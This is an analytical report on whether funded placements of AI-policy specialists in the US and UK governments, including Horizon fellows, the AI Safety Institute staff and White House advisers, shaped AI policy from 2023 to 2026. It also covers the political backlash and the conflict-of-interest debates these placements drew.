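Bills are also an imperfect measure of influence. Kao and Ji credit an office with every bill it co-sponsors from the start, including bills that another office mostly wrote. By this measure, people in most legislative jobs produced three to four times as much as people in a typical non-legislative job, while chiefs of staff produced about a third as much. A chief of staff could still have at least as much power as a legislative assistant, since the chief may decide which bills the office introduces.

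Aides had less influence over a bill's politics. The Representative explained about 70% of the differences between offices on the usual left-right scale. On a second scale, which picks up disagreements that are less partisan, staff explained about 80%. If that result applies to AI, aides will have more influence over AI policy as long as it doesn't become an ordinary partisan issue. The second scale is hard to interpret, though, because it combines all the disagreements that the left-right scale doesn't capture.

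### Which offices gain from experienced staff

In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) studied House members from 1997 to 2013 to see whether experience makes staff more useful. They used a score for how far each member's bills got, with more credit for important ones. The average member scores 1, and one extra point roughly equals introducing another major bill and getting it enacted.

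Members scored 17% higher when their longest-serving legislative aide had five more years of experience. The increase was 14% for members who didn't chair a committee and 36% for those who did. The average member gained little or nothing when the office's legislative staff had more total years of experience, and hiring more legislative staff or spending more on them didn't help either.

Chairs scored 4.66 on average, so an increase of that size matters a lot. Three more years of experience for a chair's most senior legislative aide was associated with about one additional major law. Few people ever chair a committee, however, and chairs accounted for only 161 of the 3,391 observations in the study's main analysis, each covering one member for one two-year Congress. The study also counted only personal staff and excluded committee staff, which many policy fellows join.

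Members who are keen to pass laws may hire better aides. Crosson and colleagues believe they have dealt with this by comparing each member with the same member at other times. That removes differences in ambition that stay constant over a career. But a member who becomes more interested in lawmaking might hire a veteran aide that same year, and the comparison would then overstate the aide's effect.

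Among first-term members, five more years of total staff experience also went with an 11% higher score. This result is weaker because it compares different members, and the most ambitious newcomers may look for experienced aides. It is still of practical interest because the November 2026 election brought in many new Democrats.

Kao and Ji found no clear evidence that an aide's experience affects the number of bills. The two results may be compatible, since veteran aides are rare and might improve a bill's chances without increasing the number of bills. The average aide in the more recent data stayed in Congress for just over two years, and the more productive aides left sooner.

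In 1995, the House barred a group of shared staff organisations from using its official resources. The members who led them lost legislative staff and became less effective lawmakers, according to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*. This is useful evidence because the members didn't choose to lose their aides. Republicans had just taken control of the House, which would have made many Democrats less effective anyway, but the analysis allowed for members' partisan standing. The members also lost the organisations, so the loss of staff may not explain all of the decline.

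### What aides believe

Staff may also affect how members vote. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) used employment records in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* and found that members who had employed the same aides were more alike in their effectiveness and policy preferences, even after accounting for other measurable similarities. But like-minded members may hire from each other for reasons the records don't capture. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, members who shared personal staff weren't consistently more likely to vote the same way.

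Influential aides can also misjudge what constituents want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked roughly 100 senior congressional staff to estimate how many of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. The aides' answers were often far from estimates based on opinion polls. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information judged their constituents' views less accurately, and many aides seemed to assume that constituents agreed with them.

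The sample was small, and the aides who answered may have been unusual. The study also can't fully separate the groups' influence from the aides' own reasons for listening to them. Still, it suggests that an office with one knowledgeable staff member might depend less on industry lobbyists. It also suggests that a fellow who has spent years among people worried about AI could easily overestimate how worried voters are.

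### Informing officials without placing anyone

The best evidence that information alone can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they saw them. They put more value on larger studies.

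In the second experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Telling a mayor raised the chance that the municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. This result is more encouraging than the doorstep conversations Segerie cites, because the experiment measured what governments did as well as what people thought. It is also more convincing than any of the staff studies, because the mayors were chosen at random.

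If briefing a state government cost $5,000, an invented figure, briefing all 50 states would cost $250,000, about half as much as one additional person in government. At the Brazilian rate, the briefings would lead five more states to adopt the policy.

Few AI policies are as easy to get adopted as reminder letters, which are cheap, uncontroversial and backed by good evidence that they worked, and which a mayor could introduce without a new law. A standard form for reporting AI incidents might come close once a state has a reporting law. A licensing system for frontier models would need legislation, specialist staff and years of work, and companies would fight it. Nobody has tested whether a short briefing makes a policy like that more likely.

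Placement also does not require the donor to know what to recommend, as a briefing does. This is a better argument for placement than any of the measured effects, because no study has compared a briefing with a placed specialist on the same decision.

### From routine work to rare decisions

Placement programmes aim to influence a few decisions that may never recur, such as how a regulator defines a dangerous model. The methods in these studies can't measure influence on such decisions. Kao and Ji could detect an aide's arrival from the number of bills the office co-sponsored. When they tried the same test with bills that became law, the estimates were too imprecise because so few bills pass. It would be even harder to attribute a single decision about AI to one person.

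In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies, where more people can block a leader's plans. National leaders and congressional fellows have very different jobs, but the US procurement study found a similar pattern, with individuals making the most difference in complex contracts that left more to their judgement.

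How much discretion an official has may be a better guide to their influence than their title. An adviser to the White House's Super Intelligence Force might affect testing standards more than a more senior official who administers a detailed law.

The Italian and Chilean results support placing people at the head of an organisation, although outside programmes can rarely get anyone such a job. The congressional results support placing people with someone powerful. Kao and Ji also found that good aides added more when they worked for an effective Representative. A donor who can only place junior people should therefore care a lot about which office they join, and a committee chair's office is the obvious first choice. Horizon, for example, could tell its fellows which offices pass the most legislation.

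The case for long service is strongest for veteran congressional aides and experienced procurement officers. Aides' effects ended when they left, so someone who stays five years can contribute about five times as much as a one-year fellow, even without getting better at the job. A one-year fellowship is easier to justify on its own when the relevant decision is near, because a good aide makes a difference almost immediately.

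## What AI-policy placements changed and what lasted

For decisions too rare to measure statistically, the alternative is to ask the same four questions about individual cases since 2023. Was the person in the job before the decision? Does the resulting text or action match what they wanted? Would it probably have happened without them? Did it last?

Judging whether something would have happened anyway always involves some guesswork. The people who know most also tend to have a stake in the answer, because former officials want credit for what worked and their opponents want someone to blame.

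### Biden's order and RAND's drafts

Ben Buchanan was working in the White House long before Biden signed his AI order in October 2023. Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, had brought him in on a personnel loan from Georgetown, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny was the founding director of the Georgetown think tank where Buchanan worked. Buchanan became chief AI adviser to Bruce Reed, one of Biden's closest aides. Reich credits Buchanan as a chief architect of the order, but Reich joined the government six months after Biden signed it and didn't see the drafting.

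By 2023 Matheny was running RAND, a large non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. His colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also worked in the White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee 41 days before Biden signed the order. Alstott (2023) recommended six government actions in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. A year later Ted Cruz (2024), then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six", but comparing the order with Alstott's recommendations doesn't support that claim. Cruz was attacking both RAND and the order, so he had an interest in making RAND's influence look as large as possible.

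| What Alstott asked for | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for big training runs | Required reports, set no security standard, and planned identity checks only for foreign customers of cloud services |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Used the same threshold, but developers only had to report what protection they had |
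| Independent assessors check these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Required developers to report their own test results, and gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check their customers | Set up a screening framework that bound only buyers with federal research money |
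| Sellers screen DNA fragments longer than 50 base pairs for dangerous sequences | Used the same framework, which started at 200 and was due to reach 50 in October 2026 |

The order covered five of Alstott's six subjects but adopted none of his requests in full. It left out the most demanding request, an outside check that could stop a release.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the most striking match, but it doesn't show who took it from whom. Cruz's letter cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on frontier models. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. If RAND staff were already working on the text in September, the ideas Alstott described to senators may already have been in the draft. In either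 case, RAND had some influence on the order when neither Matheny nor Alstott held a government post, though both had held one recently, which presumably helped.

Without Buchanan and RAND, Biden would almost certainly still have signed some order on AI. Companies had agreed to voluntary commitments that summer, and the order also covered jobs, immigration and civil rights, which had little to do with RAND. The reporting requirement is the part most likely to have been missing or weaker.

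The reporting requirement in Biden's order didn't last. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10²⁶ computing threshold survived because California and New York wrote it into their laws. DNA screening also stayed on the agenda. Trump told the White House science office in May 2025 to revise or replace Biden's framework, and his AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*. They could advise another administration from there, as the RAND staff did.

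Another policy that Buchanan worked on has lasted longer. The Washington Examiner credits him with a role in restricting exports of the best AI chips to China. It says the Trump administration rescinded the rule, but the administration actually rescinded a later rule, in May 2025, that limited exports to most of the world. The original October 2022 restrictions on China stayed in force, though Trump later allowed sales of some chips they had blocked. These restrictions are the most durable policy associated with a placed specialist, but Marsh was uncertain whether their overall effect was good or bad.

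### Fellows in Congress, 2023 and 2024

Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Both committees oversee NIST, so these fellows were well placed when Congress considered whether to write the new AI Safety Institute into law.

In July 2024 the Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute, and in September the House committee approved its own version. More than 60 companies and advocacy groups, including leading AI developers, then urged Congress to pass one of the bills before the end of the year. Both lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

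The bills were roughly what AI-safety funders wanted, but the fellows should not get much credit for them. Senior legislators sponsored the bills, including Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, and industry wanted them too. Fellows may have improved the wording, but nobody outside the committees can check. Host offices also achieved little with other AI bills. Members introduced well over a hundred in those two years, and none that imposed safety duties on frontier developers became law.

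In June 2026 the House Science Committee tried again to put CAISI into law, voting unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately. The committee's second attempt is the best argument from Congress for caring about how many fellows stay. A fellow from 2023 who was still on the committee's staff could have used what they learned from the first attempt, whereas one who left after a year would have worked only on the bill that failed.

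### The US AI Safety Institute

Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House in February 2024 to become the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Reich and Paul Christiano started there on the same day that April. Christiano was a well-known AI-safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. He was responsible for developing the institute's tests, and Reich counts the detailed agreements on the institute's access to companies' models as part of that work.

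All three were in their jobs before the institute had tested anything. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to new models. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company before release. Christiano's non-profit had done similar work on GPT-4 in early 2023, so the institute's work closely matched what he had wanted.

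Some testing would probably have happened without Christiano. The companies had promised access in 2023, before the institute existed, and Reich thinks they were easy to persuade because the arrangement was in their interest. They could say they weren't grading their "own homework", and outside tests might help them if someone sued after an accident. Reich and his colleagues worried that the public would mistake the tests for a certificate of safety. Britain was also already testing models. Without Christiano, the American tests might have started later or been less expert, but there is no good evidence about how much.

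The institute did surprisingly well in the first months of Trump's second term. In March 2025 Reich said that, to the best of his knowledge, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary commitments and the vast majority of the staff had stayed. He thought the institute's focus on national-security risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, had helped, because the new administration also had reason to worry about them. Reich wasn't a detached observer, since he had helped build the institute and had his "fingers crossed" for it, but CAISI did survive.

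In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then replaced him almost immediately with Chris Fall. Officials said the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported that the White House had only just realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of experience that had qualified him for it. Fall resigned after about three months, and the director of NIST has run CAISI temporarily since then.

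CAISI also stopped publishing its test results. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about reports that the center had been ordered to stop (Senator Budd's office, 2026). By October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

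Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, closer to one-fifth, because the center is also spending half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

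The people who set up the institute left behind an office, a working relationship with the companies and some testing methods. They could not protect its independence, because it had never been established in law. Such a law could have required the institute to publish its results.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which initially emphasized building Britain's own capability. That month Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made him chair of the taskforce in June. By autumn the taskforce was focusing on whether frontier models were dangerous, and in November Sunak made it a permanent institute.

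Hogarth wanted the new emphasis, but Sunak may have already decided on it and chosen him for that reason. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, and Hogarth's opinions were so well known that the government probably considered them when appointing him. Hogarth's contribution is easier to see in the hiring, since a more conventional chair might not have persuaded such researchers to join a government body within months.

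Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, was Sunak's representative for the November 2023 summit. After Labour won the 2024 election, he wrote the new government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and then advised the prime minister until summer 2025. Most of the plan's 50 recommendations aimed at growth, through measures such as more computing power and faster adoption of AI, though it also recommended continued support for the institute. A donor who had backed Clifford because of the summit would have supported someone who stayed influential under both parties but spent much of his time on other work.

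Jade Leung's career is closer to what placement funders hope for. She was an early leader of GovAI, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and worked at OpenAI before joining the British taskforce. She became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser. Donors had supported GovAI, where she built her expertise, years before anyone knew Britain would want a testing institute. Someone else would have filled the post without her, but in 2023 very few people had worked on both AI policy and frontier models.

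The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Labour changed its name from Safety to Security in February 2025 but kept it open and kept its technical team together. It had far more money than the American institute from the beginning, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

The institute still has no power to make companies cooperate. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in mid-2026 the institute was still testing by voluntary agreement, according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge also thinks political support for the institute has weakened under the current government and that it could be dismantled quickly. Founders Pledge is paying for a campaign to prevent that, so it has a reason to take the more pessimistic view.

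### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025, three months after Trump ordered an AI action plan. Ball came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and was known for his newsletter, in which he argued against SB 1047. AI-safety funders didn't place him. He was the main staff author of the plan, which the White House published on July 23, and he left the following month.

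He later told Statecraft, a series of interviews about how government works, that he had made a point of visiting the agencies he worked with most and found this "enormously useful". He also thought many people in government still had no settled way of thinking about AI. If so, an energetic adviser could change more minds on AI than on a subject like tax, where people already have positions. Kao and Ji's finding that aides matter more on less partisan questions is consistent with this.

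The plan was mostly about removing obstacles to AI companies, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the plan as treating AI as a race, mainly with China. That suited Ball, but also David Sacks and Kratsios, who were in charge of the plan and signed it. Trump had set its direction in January, so there would have been a plan in favour of light regulation even without Ball.

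The plan made CAISI responsible for evaluating advanced models and bringing AI experts into government, among other things, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress). The testing could have gone elsewhere. In mid-2025 Kratsios had suggested that the Energy Department, the military or the intelligence agencies could assess whether AI helps people build weapons of mass destruction, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Somebody must have argued for giving CAISI a large role, and it may have been Ball. But CAISI had other supporters, since Lutnick had already decided to keep the center and the companies liked working with it.

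IFP, which wants Congress to give CAISI much more money, thinks $15 million is too little for the tasks in the plan. Within a year, Trump's June 2026 order had reduced the Commerce Department to a consulting role in the new cyber tests, and CAISI had stopped publishing. So CAISI's central role in the plan was in doubt even though the president hadn't changed.

Ball probably had more effect in four months than most fellows have in a year, because he was drafting a document the president had ordered, with a deadline, and he agreed with his bosses about most of it. He gave funders who want testing some of what they hoped for, though they hadn't paid for any of his work and he disagrees with many of them about regulation.

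### The people behind the June 2026 order

At least two versions of the June 2026 order can be compared, the one Trump postponed in May and the one he signed. The White House called off the first signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying in, according to Lawfare. Trump had spoken to Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, since the previous evening. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

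Kratsios, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on that draft, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived it, that the period of early access to new models fell from 90 days to 30, and that little else of substance changed.

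*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) gives Sacks more credit. A source credits him with the 30 days, keeping the system voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. It's hard to tell how much he changed. WIRED writes that the May version would have required companies to give access, but Lawfare describes that version as voluntary too. The accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, who may well have favoured one camp.

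Even by the most modest account, the access period shrank by two-thirds after Sacks and the companies complained. This is the clearest example in these cases of outside pressure on a text. Sacks no longer had his White House job by then, but he co-chaired an outside advisory council and could still reach the president by phone.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos had put AI hacking on the agenda that spring. An administration worried about such models would probably have acted even without Wiles or Bessent. Executives at several large AI firms also told officials they couldn't delay action forever. Without Sacks, the order would probably have been somewhat stricter.

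A funder trying to place people for this decision would have had trouble picking the office. According to Horizon, the national cyber director's office reportedly led much of the drafting with only a few dozen staff, while the National Security Council's cyber team, a more obvious choice, wasn't central. Horizon also says Treasury had "very limited involvement in AI policy six months ago". Bessent changed that largely by himself. He called in the heads of the biggest banks the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets Treasury's lead role in a new cybersecurity clearinghouse as partly a recognition of his efforts. Horizon recruits people for offices like these and advertised a fellowship in the same article, so it benefits if the offices seem short of experts. But its account of Treasury weakens the case that anyone, including Horizon,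 can place people in the right office early.

### Work that leaves no trace

People who advise officials often argue that most policy work is hidden from the public, because a memo that persuades a minister usually stays in the ministry and an adviser who boasts about it won't get another meeting. They are probably right. White House aides wrote the final wording of the June order on the morning Trump signed it, and the public doesn't know whose sentences went in. Documents first showed in 2026 how Buchanan had got into the White House in 2021.

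Unfortunately, someone who achieved nothing can also say that their best work is confidential. Suppose that a useful placement leaves a public trace 20% of the time and that a useless one seems to leave one 10% of the time, by coincidence. A funder who began with an even chance that a placement was useful, and then saw no trace of it, should now put the chance at:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 47%

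Seeing no public results is therefore almost no evidence that a placement failed, while seeing an apparent success would raise the chance that it worked to only 67%. These numbers are invented, and a funder who knows the office well could make better estimates, but public results alone won't establish whether the placement worked.

Some successes leave no trace. If a fellow talks a committee out of a harmful clause, the bill reads the same as if nobody had proposed the clause. Failures are also easy to miss, because programmes don't write profiles of fellows whose memos went unread. An adviser can also look successful by recommending things that officials were about to do anyway, and counting how often official documents repeat an adviser's wording would reward this.

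Judging people one at a time can also understate what they achieved together. Suppose that three people pressed for the reporting duty in Biden's order and that any two of them would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero, yet without any of them there would have been no reporting duty. Open Philanthropy supported much of the group. It gave Buchanan's think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021, by the Washington Examiner's count, and also funded RAND and Horizon. It should therefore ask what would have happened without the whole network. Biden's order would probably have had a weaker section on frontier models. The June 2026 order would probably have been much the same, since the people who fought over it came from outside the network.

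Dated documents are the most useful evidence here. Alstott's testimony shows more clearly than any interview would have what RAND didn't get. A placement programme could ask its fellows to write down what they hope a decision will contain before it is made, and open the notes after the fellows leave government. Host offices might object, and the notes wouldn't prove who caused what, but they would stop people from deciding afterwards that they had wanted whatever happened.

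On the four questions, the cases come out roughly like this:

| Case | In post beforehand? | Did they get what they wanted? | Without them? | What was left by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Buchanan was; the RAND staff had left government | Partly | An order with weaker duties for frontier developers | Trump revoked it; two states kept its threshold |
| Fellows in Congress, 2023–24 | Yes | No, the bills died | Probably the same | A House committee approved a similar bill in 2026 |
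| US AI Safety Institute | Yes | Mostly, until 2025 | Some testing, perhaps later or less expert | An office with no permanent head, no published results and little money |
| UK institute | Yes, for the permanent institute | Mostly | Some institute, perhaps with weaker technical staff | Well funded and staffed, without legal powers |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Ball was, for about three months | Mostly | A similar plan, perhaps with less for CAISI | CAISI's role shrank within a year |
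| June 2026 order | The officials were; Sacks had left his post | Both camps got part of it | Some response to Mythos, stricter without Sacks | Too early to judge |

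## Conflicts of interest and the political reaction to funded placements

The network of donors, think tanks and officials behind part of Biden's AI order also gave the order's opponents an argument against it. Funded placements can backfire if reporters trace a fellow's salary to a donor, critics say the donor has captured the office, and other offices then decide that a free specialist isn't worth the trouble. Such reporting and criticism have appeared repeatedly since 2023, but there is much less evidence that offices have stopped taking fellows.

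### Press investigations and Senate letters

Politico published its first long article on Horizon's fellows in October 2023. Lazzaro (2023) recounts in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Politico found Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation and relied mainly on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

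Lazzaro compared this with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant for Horizon's first class was about 4% of that. But the sums aren't really comparable, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

That December Politico reported on RAND's drafts for Biden's order, and Ted Cruz took up the story nine months later. In a letter posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, he gave Jason Matheny two weeks to name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order. He also asked for the names of people whom other organisations had paid to work at RAND since January 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that he complained in letters to federal agencies that fellows on personnel loans might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American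 people".

Cruz got some of the ties wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also listed Matheny as a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, as Anthropic announced the following May. Matheny's actual tie to Anthropic was still awkward, because he was a trustee while RAND's staff were helping with the order.

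In January 2025 Cruz, who distrusted funded placements, became chairman of the committee. The committee oversees NIST and was one of the most useful host offices for an AI specialist.

The Washington Examiner looked more closely at what the fellows did. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched export controls at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks had taken a hard line on China for years, so he may have introduced it without the fellow's influence.

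### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic began with a dispute over how the Pentagon, as a customer, could use the company's models in classified settings, and talks broke down early in 2026. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The dispute did not involve a placement programme, but a job at Anthropic had become a liability for anyone who wanted to work for this administration.

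In mid-September, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, officials attacked effective altruism by name. Most AI-safety funders grew out of this movement, which promotes using evidence to work out how to do the most good. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology behind the movement "pretty dystopian". David Sacks said that groups linked to it belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

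Critics soon began to target individuals. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) described Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor and reported that critics accused his network of running a coordinated campaign. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the face of AI "doomerism".

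*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the campaign against effective altruism to fears that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The movement was also an easy target for a Republican administration because about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey. But the campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public about AI. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

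It also didn't stop the administration from acting on safety. Trump signed his accord with Anthropic and five other companies before the end of the month. Michael now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a specialist on a fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving might have to ask him for a job.

### Who has lost a post

The clearest case is Collin Burns, who reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The government was still willing to use Anthropic's technology, as Mitchell notes, and the NSA reportedly had access to Mythos at the time.

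Burns wasn't a placed fellow, as far as anyone has reported. His case shows that having worked for an AI company can lose someone a job, which is a different problem from having a donor pay their salary.

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute because of his links to effective altruism. He joined the institute the next month anyway.

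No public report names a Horizon fellow whom an office dismissed or refused because of the programme's funding. Horizon's largest class so far came more than two years after Politico's first article, so the press coverage evidently didn't deter most hosts. But Horizon chose that class before the September 2026 campaign. Refusals are also hard to document, since a chief of staff who dislikes a candidate's funding can decline by not replying.

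If Republicans boycotted Horizon's fellows, Horizon would lose nine of the 15 congressional placements that the Washington Examiner counted. Democratic offices could absorb some of those people after January, but Trump's appointees will run the federal agencies until 2029.

### Secrecy, present harms and a single circle

Lazzaro's description of the fellows' influence as covert is only partly fair, because anyone who looked could find out who paid and roughly where the fellows worked. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and disclosed that part of a $2.5 million grant to RAND, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, would pay for training in technology policy. Horizon published a list of its fellows, which Cruz's footnotes cite.

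Other funding is harder to trace. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* found that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was getting its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Horizon has also received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which lets donors give from an account without publishing their names. People outside an office also cannot tell which clauses of a bill a fellow wrote.

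Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it doesn't "take or advance particular policy positions" and that hosts direct all the fellows' work. This is a good answer to the claim that fellows take orders from donors, but a weaker one to the claim that donors choose people who already agree with them and so don't need to give orders. Horizon says it doesn't screen for ideology, and a source close to it said some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism.

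This objection is harder to dismiss because of how Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, views philanthropy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors are well placed to back causes that have a strong ethical argument but may never win a majority. That is a reasonable case for funding unpopular research, but a much less comfortable reason to pay for staff in a legislature, where majorities are supposed to decide. The conflict has become smaller on AI because most voters are now worried about it too.

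The critics quoted in Politico also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from immediate problems and towards long-term risks. Horizon again replies that the host picks the subjects. A small office may well have only one person who understands AI, and if that person spends the year on biological weapons, nobody may get round to working on discriminatory hiring software. But there is little sign of such a shift across Congress. The federal bills on frontier safety lapsed, while the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, became law in 2025.

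The complaint about a single intellectual circle is the most convincing of the three. One of Horizon's co-founders and its senior director for programmes had both worked at Matheny's Georgetown think tank. Matheny later ran RAND, which hosted Horizon fellows, and he sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy funded all three organisations. The organisations may have hired from one another because few other people knew the subject, but people who learned it together can share the same mistakes.

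They also share a reputation, which suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, once effective altruism's best-known donor, was convicted of fraud. Berger says the effective altruist label now carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. But Coefficient Giving still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure.

### Donors' shares in AI companies

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Around the same time, Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House from a think tank funded almost entirely by Moskovitz's foundation. The main funder of the officials' former employer therefore stood to gain if Anthropic did well. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is also married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

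Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained, so his pay didn't ultimately come from the donor. He told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but the charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well. If the stake doubled in value, the gain would equal about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

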